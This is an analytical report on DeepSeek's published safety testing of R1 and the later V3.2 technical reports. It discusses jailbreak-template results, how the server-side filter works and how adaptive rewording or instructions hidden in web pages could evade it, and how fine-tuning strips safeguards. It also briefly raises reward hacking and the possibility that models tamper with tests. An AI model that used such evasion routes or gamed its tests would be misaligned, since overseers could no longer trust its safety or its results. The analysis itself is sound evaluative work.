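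The comparison includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, so DeepSeek must also have run at least part of this test after releasing R1. It may have tried the questions on R1 earlier. The supplement gives no dates for the in-house tests.

### Fifty languages

DeepSeek then translated its questions into 50 languages. It translated the full set for widely used languages and only a sample for the others, for a total of 9,330 questions. Each safe answer earned 5 points, each refusal 4 and each unsafe answer none. If $s$ is the percentage of safe answers and $r$ the percentage of refusals, the final score out of 100 is

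$$S = s + 0.8\,r$$

A model that refused every question would therefore score 80. R1 scored slightly less than that without the filter, at 74.2, and 85.9 with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 88.3 and GPT-4o scored 75.2. DeepSeek concluded that its service had reached "state-of-the-art levels" of multilingual safety, but the filter mostly produces refusals, and refusals score highly on this test.

R1's behaviour varied little between languages, although safety training in one language may carry over badly to another. GPT-4o's score fell to 51.0 in Tibetan and V3's to 50.4 in Somali. Without the filter, R1's scores ranged from 66.8 in Vietnamese to 84.1 in Urdu. DeepSeek treated any language scoring below 60 as high-risk and found none for R1. R1 apparently protects speakers of less common languages about as well as everyone else.

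### Jailbreaks

The earlier tests used requests that were not deliberately disguised. For the last test, DeepSeek collected 2,232 jailbreak templates, ready-made texts meant to stop a model from refusing. It combined them at random with its in-house questions and had GPT-4o judge the answers again, with instructions adapted to detecting jailbreaks. The table gives the percentages of unsafe answers and refusals without and with the templates.

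| | Unsafe, plain question | Unsafe, with jailbreak | Refused, plain question | Refused, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 without filter | 25.2 | 85.9 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| R1 with filter | 8.5 | 4.3 | 27.3 | 87.3 |
| V3 without filter | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| V3 with filter | 5.3 | 2.3 | 25.4 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8 | 29.7 | 5.4 | 25.2 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 | 17.1 | 57.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 | 3.6 | 21.9 |
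| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 50.4 | 79.8 |

Out of every 1,000 jailbreak prompts, R1 on its own gave an unsafe answer to 859. With the filter on, 43 unsafe answers got through. (The number 85.9 also appears elsewhere in the safety report as a score where higher is better. Here it is the percentage of unsafe answers.)

The filtered service gave unsafe answers less often under attack (4.3%) than to plain questions (8.5%). DeepSeek didn't explain why. A likely reason is that jailbreak templates are long and full of suspicious words, so they set off the keyword check more often than short questions do. V3 then reviews the exchange with an instruction to look out for manipulation. The service's refusal rate under attack was therefore high, at 87.3%, but refusing is reasonable when someone is trying to break the model.

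DeepSeek's explanation for the unfiltered result is less convincing. It wrote that open-source models face more severe jailbreak problems than closed ones because copies that people run themselves lack a risk control system. Those copies do lack one, but that doesn't explain R1's unsafe rate under attack. V3 is also an open-weight model, comes from the same base model and had no filter in this test, yet its rate was 36.4%. R1's was about 50 points higher, and that difference must come from what DeepSeek did to R1 after pre-training. DeepSeek also wrote that every model it tested refused more often when attacked, but the refusal rate of R1 without the filter fell from 5.6% to 1.9%.

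The main text's comparison with GPT-4o doesn't hold here either. The two models are close on plain questions, but under attack R1 gave unsafe answers nearly three times as often. "Comparable to GPT-4o" is therefore seriously misleading as a description of the downloadable model.

### What people who download R1 get

The filter runs on DeepSeek's servers and isn't in the weights, so someone who downloads R1 gets the unfiltered model in the first row of the table. People had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times by the day the paper came out, according to Scientific American.

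DeepSeek recommended that developers who offer R1 to others build a similar filter. This is sensible advice for a company that runs a homework helper, for example. The company could write its own keyword list, reuse the published review prompt and send suspicious exchanges to V3 or another model. It would have to pay for the extra computing, and the filter would block some harmless answers.

The advice doesn't protect against people who download R1 to misuse it, because they have no reason to install a filter and DeepSeek can't install one for them. For such users the relevant figures are 25.2% and 85.9%, and even those assume that the user doesn't modify the weights.

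The referees had asked how easily someone could make R1 unsafe. DeepSeek answered with one sentence in the main text, acknowledging that further fine-tuning could compromise the model's protections, but gave no measurement. It could have measured this without much trouble by fine-tuning R1 on some harmful examples, running the 1,120 questions again, and reporting how many examples it took to raise the unsafe rate. Outside researchers had already studied the problem. In February, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Illusory Safety* that R1's safeguards were easy to remove, as were those of several closed models whose owners let customers fine-tune them.

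The exact figure may matter less because the model already gives unsafe answers to 86% of jailbreak prompts, but it still matters. A fine-tuned copy stays unsafe and can be passed on to people with no skill, whereas a jailbreak has to work anew for each request and can lower the quality of the answers.

The safety report also has no results for R1-Zero or for the six small models, which are the easiest to run on ordinary hardware.

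### Dangers outside the tests

Every test in the report measures whether R1 produces text that it shouldn't, not how much that text would help someone do harm. The difference is important for the most serious risks, because a judge model will mark a recipe for a nerve agent as unsafe whether it is vague and useless or actually works. To tell the two apart, a developer needs tests of dangerous capabilities. For example, specialists can check whether a model can correct a mistake in a laboratory procedure, or the developer can measure whether beginners do better with the model's help than without it.

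DeepSeek reported no such test for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The 40 questions on cybercrime, one of the 28 categories, test whether R1 will answer, not whether it can find or exploit a flaw in real software. The report also does not cover whether R1 would deceive its users or developers, try to avoid human control, or behave differently when it recognises a test.

The ethics statement in *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that its better reasoning gives such plans "better operational feasibility and executability". The paper includes no experiment to support this, and the safety report does not show how much more feasible the plans are than V3's, or than what a person could find with a search engine. DeepSeek may have looked into some of this privately. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation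 amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, relay a press report that it evaluated such "frontier" risks internally and did not disclose the results.

The safety report also doesn't include a risk assessment. It ranks R1 against other models and rates the result moderate, but it doesn't define what level of risk would have been too high or argue that 85.9% is acceptable for weights that nobody can withdraw.

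### Criticism and defence

A commentary in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence* criticised the paper for limited safety tests, for saying too little about where the training data came from, and for leaving open who is responsible when the model produces something harmful. It called for independent audits. The commentary's author, a researcher on AI governance, wrote in a later post, *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, that the safety evaluation was very thorough but "all static testing" that would miss what malicious users come up with.

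The last objection is partly right. DeepSeek tested 2,232 jailbreak templates, which were enough to show that R1 is vulnerable without its filter. Static tests are a bigger problem for the result with the filter. DeepSeek combined fixed templates with fixed questions and never let an attacker adapt to the filter. A real attacker who gets a refusal changes the wording and tries again, and anyone can now read the filter's review prompt and write requests to evade it. The 4.3% is therefore best read as the failure rate against people who paste in ready-made jailbreaks, and it would probably be higher against an attacker who kept trying new wording.

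The call for audits is also fair. Apart from the four sets of scores from HELM, DeepSeek chose the tests, ran them and interpreted the results itself. The referees could question the write-up, but peer reviewers don't normally rerun the experiments.

Still, the report is much better than nothing, and DeepSeek had published nothing on R1's safety before. Tech360.tv quoted Fang Liang, an expert member of China's AI Industry Alliance, describing its account of the tests as "granular". In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, another referee, said the company had "basically showed its hand", so that others can check and improve on its work. Tunstall thinks the risks of these systems are very hard to judge unless companies share this much.

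The strongest point in DeepSeek's favour is that it published R1's results both with and without the filter. Its figures for other companies' models reflect the model and any filter together, so readers can't tell how safe Claude or o1 would be if its weights leaked. They can tell for R1, and the result is embarrassing for DeepSeek. If the company had only wanted good publicity, it could have reported the 4.3% with the filter and left out the 85.9% without it. Nearly every criticism above relies on numbers that DeepSeek chose to publish.

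However, the report was out of date when it appeared. Security Boulevard described R1 and V3 as DeepSeek's latest models, but by 17 September 2025 the company had replaced V3 with V3-0324, R1 with R1-0528, and both of those with V3.1. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Those four weeks ended around the time the paper came out.

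The safety results don't carry over to the newer models, because each had new post-training. The 50-point gap between R1 and V3 under attack shows how much post-training can affect safety. V3.1 can also search the web and run commands, which adds a kind of risk that DeepSeek had little reason to cover in the report. According to DeepSeek, R1 could not use tools such as search engines, so the worst it could do was write something harmful.

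## The short V3.2-Exp report and the longer V3.2 report

DeepSeek resumed publishing technical reports with its next release, an experimental model called V3.2-Exp. It came out on 29 September 2025, a week after V3.1-Terminus, with a six-page paper, *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* (2025). On 1 December, DeepSeek released the finished V3.2 with a paper of more than twenty pages, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). The two models have the same architecture, and the December report reuses most of the September text describing it. Nearly everything new in the December report concerns post-training.

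| | V3.2-Exp report | V3.2 report |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Formulas, diagram and code for sparse attention | The same |
| Continued training | Steps, token counts and learning rates | The same |
| Reinforcement learning | Name of the algorithm and kinds of reward | Full objective, with four changes to stabilise it |
| Specialist models | Five domains, plus writing and general questions | Six domains, plus writing and general questions |
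| Agent tasks | No description | 85,267 tasks in four groups, with an account of how DeepSeek made them |
| Training compute | None | Post-training above 10% of pre-training cost |
| Capability tests | Fourteen rows, against V3.1-Terminus | Nineteen rows, against five models from other companies |
| Limitations | A promise of further testing in real use | Three admitted weaknesses |
| Safety tests and risk assessment | None | None |

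### Sparse attention

V3.2-Exp was a test of one change to the network. When an ordinary language model processes a token, it compares that token with every earlier one to work out which of them matter. Doubling the length of a text therefore roughly quadruples this part of the work. DeepSeek added a small component, the "lightning indexer", that first gives each earlier token a quick relevance score. For the current token $t$ and an earlier token $s$, the score is

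$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j=1}^{H} w_{t,j}\,\text{ReLU}\big(q_{t,j}\cdot k_s\big)$$

Here $q_{t,j}$ and $k_s$ are lists of numbers computed from the two tokens, and their product is large when the earlier token is relevant. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The indexer makes $H$ such comparisons in parallel and adds them up, weighted by $w_{t,j}$. The main attention mechanism then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, about 1.6% of the preceding tokens at the end of a 128,000-token text. The indexer still has to score every earlier token, but it is small and can use eight-bit numbers, so the whole process takes much less computation than full attention.

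DeepSeek trained an existing model, the base model of V3.1-Terminus, to work this way. It first froze everything except the indexer and trained the indexer to predict which tokens full attention weighted most heavily. This took 1,000 steps of 16 sequences each, or 2.1 billion tokens. It then turned on the selection of 2,048 tokens and trained the whole model for 15,000 steps of 480 sequences each, or 943.7 billion tokens, more than the 839 billion it had used to extend the length of input V3.1 could handle.

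DeepSeek wrote only that the distribution of the data for these stages was "totally aligned" with that of the long-context data for V3.1-Terminus. The V3.1 card describes that data only as long documents.

To isolate the effect of sparse attention, DeepSeek kept the post-training the same as for V3.1-Terminus and compared the two models on fourteen benchmarks. V3.2-Exp scored higher on seven, lower on six and the same on one. Its score fell from 86.1 to 83.6 on HMMT, a mathematics competition, and from 21.7 to 19.8 on Humanity's Last Exam. DeepSeek attributed these losses to shorter reasoning and wrote that the gap closed in intermediate versions that reasoned at similar length, but it didn't publish those versions' scores.

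The experiment is sensible, but V3.2-Exp had also trained on about 946 billion more tokens than V3.1-Terminus, and the extra training could have hidden some damage from the sparse attention. In the December report, DeepSeek cited reassuring results from outside tests. V3.2-Exp scored four points higher than its predecessor on an independent test of long documents, and the two models' ratings were closely matched on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers.

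DeepSeek also published a demonstration program and the low-level routines that run sparse attention on a graphics processor, and wrote in the report that this code was there to specify the details "unambiguously". SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for serving models, supported V3.2-Exp on the day it came out, according to LMSYS's *SGLang Day 0 Support for DeepSeek-V3.2 with Sparse Attention* (2025) and a similar post from vLLM. The vLLM team had some trouble with the indexer, which needed separate handling for reading a prompt and for writing an answer.

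The demonstration program contained a mistake, which DeepSeek corrected and explained in a note on the public model card on 17 November. The indexer and the main attention mechanism expect position information in different layouts, and the program had used the wrong one for the indexer. This could have made the model perform worse. The code was supposed to settle any ambiguity in the report, but for seven weeks it was wrong on a point the report doesn't cover.

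An engineer could use this report and the code to build sparse attention into another model, but she could not recreate V3.2-Exp because she would not have the training data.

### A late explanation of V3.1-Terminus

The September report has less than a page on post-training, but it answers some questions the V3.1 card left open. DeepSeek wrote that it had used the same pipeline, algorithm and data for V3.1-Terminus, so the description applies to both models, and probably at least roughly to V3.1 as well.

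DeepSeek first trained a set of specialist models from the same base. Five covered mathematics, competitive programming, logical reasoning, coding agents and search agents, and DeepSeek also trained for writing and general questions. Each specialist was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning in its own subject. The specialists then generated examples, with different models producing the long-reasoning answers and the direct ones, and DeepSeek trained a single model on these examples, a technique called distillation. This explains how one set of weights came to answer in two modes, which DeepSeek hadn't revealed on the V3.1 card.

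DeepSeek finished training with one round of reinforcement learning that combined reasoning, agent tasks and what it calls "human alignment". R1 had gone through separate rounds, and a model can forget in one round what it learned in the previous one. DeepSeek wrote that merging the rounds avoided this.

DeepSeek also describes the rewards more clearly than it did for V3.1. Fixed rules set the rewards for reasoning and agent tasks, with a penalty for length and a reward for staying in one language. For general tasks, a judge model scored each answer against a rubric specific to that prompt. Raschka calls this a hybrid of R1's checkable rewards and ordinary scoring by another model.

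The judge model's rewards again create a risk of reward hacking. With R1, DeepSeek had tried to prevent this by using such rewards only in the final 400 steps. In the V3.2 reports, the judged tasks are trained in the same round as all the others, and for V3.2 that round lasted "thousands of steps". DeepSeek may have found another way to prevent reward hacking, but neither report describes one.

The V3.2-Exp report, from September, only outlines the training. It includes a chart covering about 1,400 training steps, but no sample counts, rubrics or settings for the algorithm. Another laboratory could copy the plan but would have to work out nearly all the quantities itself.

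### The reinforcement-learning method in the December report

V3.2 uses the same general pipeline, with a sixth specialist for general agent tasks. DeepSeek again reported that the distilled model was only slightly worse than the specialists and that reinforcement learning closed the gap, and again gave no figures.

The most useful addition for other developers is the full training objective. It is a version of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek had used for R1. For each group of $G$ answers, DeepSeek now maximised the average of

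$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\Big(M_i\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{KL}\Big)$$

where $n_i$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the updated model's probability for one token divided by the old model's. The new factor $M_i$ is either 1 or 0. It is 0, which removes the answer from the main part of the calculation, if the answer did worse than average and also

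$$-\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\log\rho_{i,t}>\delta$$

This means the updated model is much less likely to write that answer than the old model was. Such answers turn up because DeepSeek generates a large batch and updates the model several times on parts of it, so later updates use answers from an outdated version. A model can learn from its own recent mistakes, but mistakes it would no longer make can destabilise training.

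DeepSeek made three other changes. It corrected the estimate of $D_{KL}$, the penalty for moving away from a reference model, because the usual estimate can give enormous weight to tokens that the updated model considers very unlikely. It recorded which experts processed each token when the model wrote an answer, and used the same experts when training on that answer. And when the model had chosen from only the most likely tokens, DeepSeek applied the same restriction during the update. DeepSeek said it had reused the recorded experts in this way since V3-0324. This was not in the March model card for V3-0324, so readers learned of it eight months later.

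Other researchers can implement all four changes from the formulas and descriptions, but they can't repeat DeepSeek's run because the report doesn't give values for $\varepsilon$, $\beta$, $\delta$ or the group size. DeepSeek's only guidance on the penalty was that mathematics works best with a weak one or none. The company had published most of these settings for R1 in the *Nature* supplement in September.

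For R1, DeepSeek divided each advantage $A_i$ by the group's standard deviation. The formula in the V3.2 report leaves out this step, so when one answer in four is right, that answer's advantage is 0.75 instead of 1.73. This detail is easy to misread. Even Raschka, a careful reader, describes V3.2 as keeping the original normalization, and the text around the formula adds to the confusion by referring to "normalizing" the rewards. DeepSeek published the code for running the model but not its training code, which could have settled the matter.

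The report's only statement on training compute is that post-training was budgeted more than 10% of the compute used for pre-training. That is a much larger share than for V3, whose post-training used about 0.2% as many GPU-hours as its pre-training. But DeepSeek gave no GPU-hours for V3.2 and didn't specify whether "pre-training" meant only V3's original run or also included the trillion or so tokens of later training.

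### How DeepSeek made the agent tasks

In its announcement, DeepSeek (2025) promoted a new method for producing agent training data, covering "1,800+ environments & 85k+ complex instructions". An environment here is a simulated setting, with a database and tools, in which a model can attempt a task. Most people would take these figures to mean 85,000 tasks spread over 1,800 artificial environments.

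According to the table in the report, 50,275 of the 85,267 tasks are for search agents and use a real web search. Another 24,667 are coding tasks taken from public software projects, and 5,908 are problems to solve by running code. Only the remaining 4,417, about 5%, belong to the 1,827 artificial environments. DeepSeek extracted more than a third of the 85,267 prompts from existing sources, although the report's introduction suggests that it synthesised all of them.

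To build an artificial environment for a subject such as travel planning, an agent collects data from the internet, stores it in a database and writes tools for looking things up. Then it invents a simple task, along with a program that solves the task and another that checks the solution, and makes the task harder in stages. DeepSeek gives an example in which a user wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, and with a food budget that depends on the price of the second night's hotel. Finding a plan that meets all the conditions takes a lot of searching, but a program can check one easily. DeepSeek kept only the tasks that V3.2 solved at least once in a hundred attempts.

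DeepSeek then tested whether the artificial tasks were useful for training. On 50 of them, V3.2-Exp succeeded 12% of the time and GPT-5 62%, so they were hard enough to learn from. Training an early version of V3.2 on the artificial tasks alone improved its results on three separate benchmarks of tool use, while training on only search and coding tasks did not.

For the coding tasks, DeepSeek collected bug reports from GitHub and the changes that fixed them. It kept a task only if the known fix made a failing test pass and broke no other tests. This is a good check on the task, but it doesn't stop the model from tampering with the tests, and the report doesn't mention whether DeepSeek looked for that.

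The report also describes two methods that anyone can copy. First, it includes the instructions DeepSeek used to get a model to call tools in the middle of its reasoning. The model managed this only occasionally at first, but reinforcement learning could build on the successes. Second, it explains how DeepSeek changed the handling of old reasoning. V3.1 discarded its reasoning at each new turn, while V3.2 keeps it as long as only tool results are coming back and discards it when the user writes again.

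*Agent World Model* (2026), a paper on an open system for generating task environments, notes that DeepSeek released neither its environments nor the pipeline that made them. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) criticizes several developers, including DeepSeek, for not releasing their data or describing their procedures in detail. The criticism about procedures is a little harsh on DeepSeek, whose description was good enough to give others a starting point. But the paper was trying to improve its own method, and the lack of data made its results hard to compare with those of stronger systems.

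### Benchmarks and admitted limitations

DeepSeek published a comparison of V3.2 with other companies' models, which it had not done for V3.1. The comparison covers three closed models (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) and two open-weight models (Kimi K2 Thinking and MiniMax M2). V3.2 scores close to GPT-5 on most of the reasoning tests and below Gemini on nearly all the tests.

DeepSeek was fairly open about how the software around the model affects its scores. On Terminal Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, V3.2 scored 46.4 with Anthropic's Claude Code framework. With the Terminus framework (unrelated to V3.1-Terminus), it had to run without reasoning and scored 39.3. On BrowseComp, the web-search test, it scored 51.4 normally and 67.6 when the software cleared its history of tool calls each time it neared the limit of its context window. The V3.1 model card had no such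 breakdown.

The report ends with three limitations. V3.2 knows less about the world than the leading closed models because DeepSeek used less computation to train it. It also needs more tokens to produce answers of the same quality, and it is worse at complex tasks. Earlier in the report, DeepSeek mentioned that V3.2 often checks its own work repeatedly until it exceeds its maximum length.

All of these are limits on the model's usefulness. The September report ended similarly, with a promise of large-scale real-world testing to find "potential limitations of the sparse attention architecture". DeepSeek had already published the weights by then.

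### The Speciale variant

DeepSeek released a second model on 1 December, V3.2-Speciale, and described it mostly by how it differs from V3.2. DeepSeek trained Speciale only on reasoning data, with a smaller penalty for long answers. It also added data and rewards from DeepSeekMath-V2, a model for mathematical proofs that it had released four days earlier with its own paper.

Speciale used about 77,000 tokens on average on Codeforces problems, compared with 42,000 for V3.2, and its rating was 2701, compared with 2386 for V3.2. It reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 out of 42, and of the International Olympiad in Informatics, where its score would have placed it tenth.

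The report explains how DeepSeek got these results. For each informatics problem, DeepSeek generated 500 programs, removed those that failed the sample tests or where the model gave up, and used the 50 attempts the rules allow to submit those with the longest reasoning. For the mathematics problems, the model wrote a proof, graded it and revised it until it gave the proof full marks or reached a limit. DeepSeek also published the final submissions, so outsiders can check the answers and, with enough computing power, try the whole procedure.

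The announcement described Speciale as "API-only for now", meaning available only through DeepSeek's paid service, at a temporary address that would close two weeks later, on 15 December. That was misleading, because Willison listed both models the same day as open weights under the MIT licence, at 690 GB each. Anyone who downloaded the weights could keep using Speciale after the address closed, and DeepSeek could not monitor that use or switch the model off.

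The training data also matters for safety. DeepSeek wrote that it trained V3.2 on a combination of "reasoning, agent, and human alignment data" and Speciale exclusively on reasoning data. Taken literally, this means that Speciale, the stronger reasoner, had no human-alignment training at this stage, though it may have learned to refuse some requests elsewhere, for instance from its base model. DeepSeek released R1-Zero in a similar state in January, but that was a research model with hard-to-read output, while DeepSeek presented Speciale as a rival to Gemini 3.0 Pro.

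### What the reports contain on safety

The V3.2 report does not contain the words "safety", "misuse", "risk" or "red-teaming". "Harm" appears only as part of "harmonizes", in the first sentence of the abstract, which is about efficiency and performance. "Refusal" appears once, in the account of the informatics olympiad, for programs that DeepSeek discarded because the model had declined to solve the problem. "Bias" has only its statistical meaning or refers to people's preferences between models. "Compliance" is part of a department's name in the list of contributors.

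"Human alignment" appears twice, once among the kinds of training that DeepSeek merged into a single round and once among the kinds of data that it distilled from its specialists. DeepSeek didn't define the term. It could include teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests, as the last round of R1's training did, or it could mostly mean making answers pleasant and helpful. None of DeepSeek's listed specialists is for safety. The rubrics for general tasks might have included safety criteria, but DeepSeek didn't publish the rubrics. It also reported no result for human alignment, whereas mathematics has four rows in the main table.

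The shorter September report has the phrase "human alignment" once, in the same sense, and nothing else on the subject.

The V3.2 report cites Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 system card for a tool that clears an agent's history. Both reports cite the *Nature* version of the R1 paper for its work on reasoning and reinforcement learning. That paper's supplement, published twelve days before V3.2-Exp, contains DeepSeek's own safety report, so DeepSeek already had test questions, jailbreak templates and a procedure for grading the answers. Running these tests on V3.2 would have cost very little compared with training it, and the results would have fitted in one table.

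The model cards don't fill the gap. On the card for V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that its agent training improves "compliance and generalization", which in context means that the model follows instructions better. The only real warning is about a piece of software that reads the model's output. DeepSeek advised against using it in a finished product without proper error handling, because the model sometimes produces badly formatted text. The V3.2-Exp card has the correction to the demonstration program and no safety information. (DeepSeek issued another card for V3.2 in April 2026, more than four months after the release.)

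### The December criticism

The missing safety information drew complaints within days. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow* that the report contained no safety testing or safety information of any kind, although the release was irreversible. He would apparently have accepted a single sentence saying that DeepSeek had tested the model and was confident in it, or that it saw no need for tests. He also quoted David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, who had checked the model card and found no mention of misuse or safety.

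Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, by the journalist Shakeel Hashim, made a similar case more cautiously. Hashim acknowledged that DeepSeek might have tested the models without publishing the results, but said that skipping the tests for an open-weight release would be extremely irresponsible.

The critics are right about what the documents contain. It is less clear how much the omission mattered, and there are some reasonable arguments in DeepSeek's defence.

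The best of them is that V3.2 was probably too weak to be very dangerous. The critics largely accept this. Mowshowitz thought V3.2 did worse in practice than on benchmarks and was well short of the frontier, and Hashim wrote it likely wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. A reader who replied to Mowshowitz saw nothing particularly dangerous in any current model, apart from "mundane threats like hackers using them to hack better".

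A critic might not put much weight on that exception being mundane, because DeepSeek had just trained V3.2 on tens of thousands of coding tasks and reported that it scored higher than GPT-5 at working from a command line.

 

DeepSeek could itself have argued that V3.2 was too far behind the frontier to be dangerous, but that would have been hard to reconcile with an abstract that puts V3.2 level with GPT-5 and Speciale above it. Being behind the frontier is also only relative. Hashim noted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all warned that their models were close to being able to help novices make biological weapons. A developer some months behind them will reach the same point some months later, and has to run tests to notice. Transformer gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. People discovered only after its release that it could produce sexual images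 of children, and copies still circulate although the original has been withdrawn. V3.2 probably did little harm of the gravest kind, but being behind the frontier doesn't justify releasing a model without checking what it can do.

A defender could also argue that V3.2 gave malicious users little that was new, because similar weights were already public. DeepSeek's own table supports this for question answering, but the argument is much weaker for agent work. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 84.5 on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond and V3.2 scored 82.4, and the two are about equal in mathematics. But V3.2 beat Kimi by 46.4 to 35.7 on Terminal Bench and by 38.0 to 20.4 on MCP-Mark, a test of tool use. DeepSeek wrote that V3.2 significantly outperformed existing open models, so it can't also defend the release by saying that V3.2 added little to them. Speciale had a larger lead in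 mathematics than V3.2, scoring 99.2 against Kimi's 89.4 on the February HMMT.

The last defence is that companies hosting the model can add filters, and DeepSeek's tests of R1 showed how much difference filters make. But a company needs to know how the model behaves without filters before it can decide what to filter, and the hosts had little information about this. NVIDIA describes V3.2 on its service as ready for commercial use, explains that another company developed it, and refers readers to DeepSeek's model card, which has nothing on safety. In its catalogue entry for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, Microsoft calls the service "Secure and managed by Microsoft" and otherwise largely repeats DeepSeek's description.

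A filter designed for a chatbot may not suit V3.2. R1's filter began by checking the user's message for keywords, so it would miss instructions hidden in a web page or file that an agent reads. No host's filter covers private copies of the weights, which were what worried Mowshowitz and Hashim.

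## Training data and compute left undisclosed from V3.1 to V3.2

From V3.1 to V3.2, DeepSeek explained its training methods in growing detail but disclosed little about its training data or compute. Readers can estimate most of the undisclosed compute from the model's size and the number of training tokens, but they can't tell from a token count whether the text came from novels, patents or another company's chatbot.

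### DeepSeek's statements about its data

DeepSeek's most specific statement about training data covers V3's base model, from which V3.1 and V3.2 descend. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek wrote that it had used only ordinary web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English, and no synthetic data (text generated by AI models). But some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek added that it had not intentionally included OpenAI output in the "cooldown", the last part of pre-training, when the developer lowers the learning rate. Developers often save their best material for the cooldown, so a rival's output would have been especially useful there.

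The statement covers only pre-training. It leaves out the 1.5 million examples on which DeepSeek fine-tuned V3, some of which it reused for R1.

DeepSeek has also published a general explanation for users, *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*. In it, DeepSeek says its pre-training data includes public online content and data licensed from other providers. It says it filters out hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible copyright violations, and removes personal information as far as it can. For the later stages of training, its research team produces data specifically for safety as well as question-and-answer pairs, a small portion of which may be based on user input. DeepSeek promises to anonymise this input and lets users opt out.

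The explanation has no figures and doesn't specify which models it applies to. V3.2's training, for example, included "human alignment" data, some of which was presumably safety data of this kind, but the share of safety data in the mix is unknown.

Some of DeepSeek's statements are also hard to reconcile. If V3's base model used only web pages and e-books, either the e-books were the licensed data or DeepSeek added licensed data for a later model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* states that the prompts for its search and coding tasks came from the internet or from models, not from real users. But DeepSeek also added examples from its "existing helpful RL datasets" to the search tasks, without explaining where those came from. In the explanation for users, DeepSeek claims to publish comprehensive technical reports for each model, but it published none for V3.1.

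### What is missing

GitHub is the only source of training material that DeepSeek named for the models from V3.1 to V3.2, and the company didn't list the software projects from which it took V3.2's coding tasks. SWE-bench Verified, on which V3.2 scored 73.1, also consists of bugs from public projects. Outsiders can't check whether the training set included some of the same projects, which limits how much they can trust the score. DeepSeek had reported screening V3's pre-training data for test questions, but the V3.2 report doesn't describe similar screening for the coding tasks.

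DeepSeek also hasn't given the share of each language or subject in its data, and it hasn't named its licensors or its web crawler, as Stanford's compilers noted. Website owners normally need a crawler's name to block it.

DeepSeek's largest omission is where it got the long documents it used to extend V3.1's context window and then to continue training for V3.2. The two stages together used about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 12% as many as V3's pre-training. The text probably includes many books, since few web pages run to 128,000 tokens, but that is a guess. It's also unclear how much of the text was new. V3.2's main stage used 4.5 times as many tokens as V3.1's training phase at the same context length, so DeepSeek either gathered much more text or trained on the same documents several times.

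DeepSeek disclosed more about R1's post-training data than about V3.2's. The R1 supplement has tables of the reinforcement-learning tasks and the fine-tuning data, along with several complete training examples. The V3.2 report gives the number of agent tasks, 85,267, but no numbers for mathematics, logic, writing or human alignment, or for the examples that specialist models generated for the final model. NVIDIA's pages on V3.1 and V3.2 both list the collection and labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed".

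### The distillation accusations

OpenAI and Anthropic have accused DeepSeek of getting some of its training data from their models. This technique, called distillation, is normal, and DeepSeek openly uses it between its own models. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors from using their models this way.

OpenAI raised the matter soon after R1 came out but declined to give Fortune (2025) details of its evidence. It was more specific in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI's internal review suggested that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers, which hid where the requests came from. OpenAI also wrote that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs automatically, and it pointed to networks of unauthorised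 resellers. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, adds that some developers suspected that the updated R1 drew on Google's Gemini, but it offers no evidence for this.

Anthropic published a more detailed accusation, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), eleven days after OpenAI's memo. Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek. Some prompts had Claude write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. Others had it grade answers against a rubric, or suggest versions of politically sensitive questions that would get past censors. Anthropic based the attribution on IP addresses, shared payment methods, synchronised timing and request metadata, which it traced to specific researchers at DeepSeek. It also accused two other Chinese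 companies, Moonshot and MiniMax. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story.

DeepSeek's share was under 1% of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to the three companies. That would be a negligible amount of text for pre-training, but it could matter in post-training. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 800,000 examples, and 150,000 exchanges would be nearly a fifth of that. The grading prompts also resemble V3.2's training, in which a judge model scored general answers against rubrics. But this is a common method, and DeepSeek had already used V3 as a judge, so the resemblance is weak evidence.

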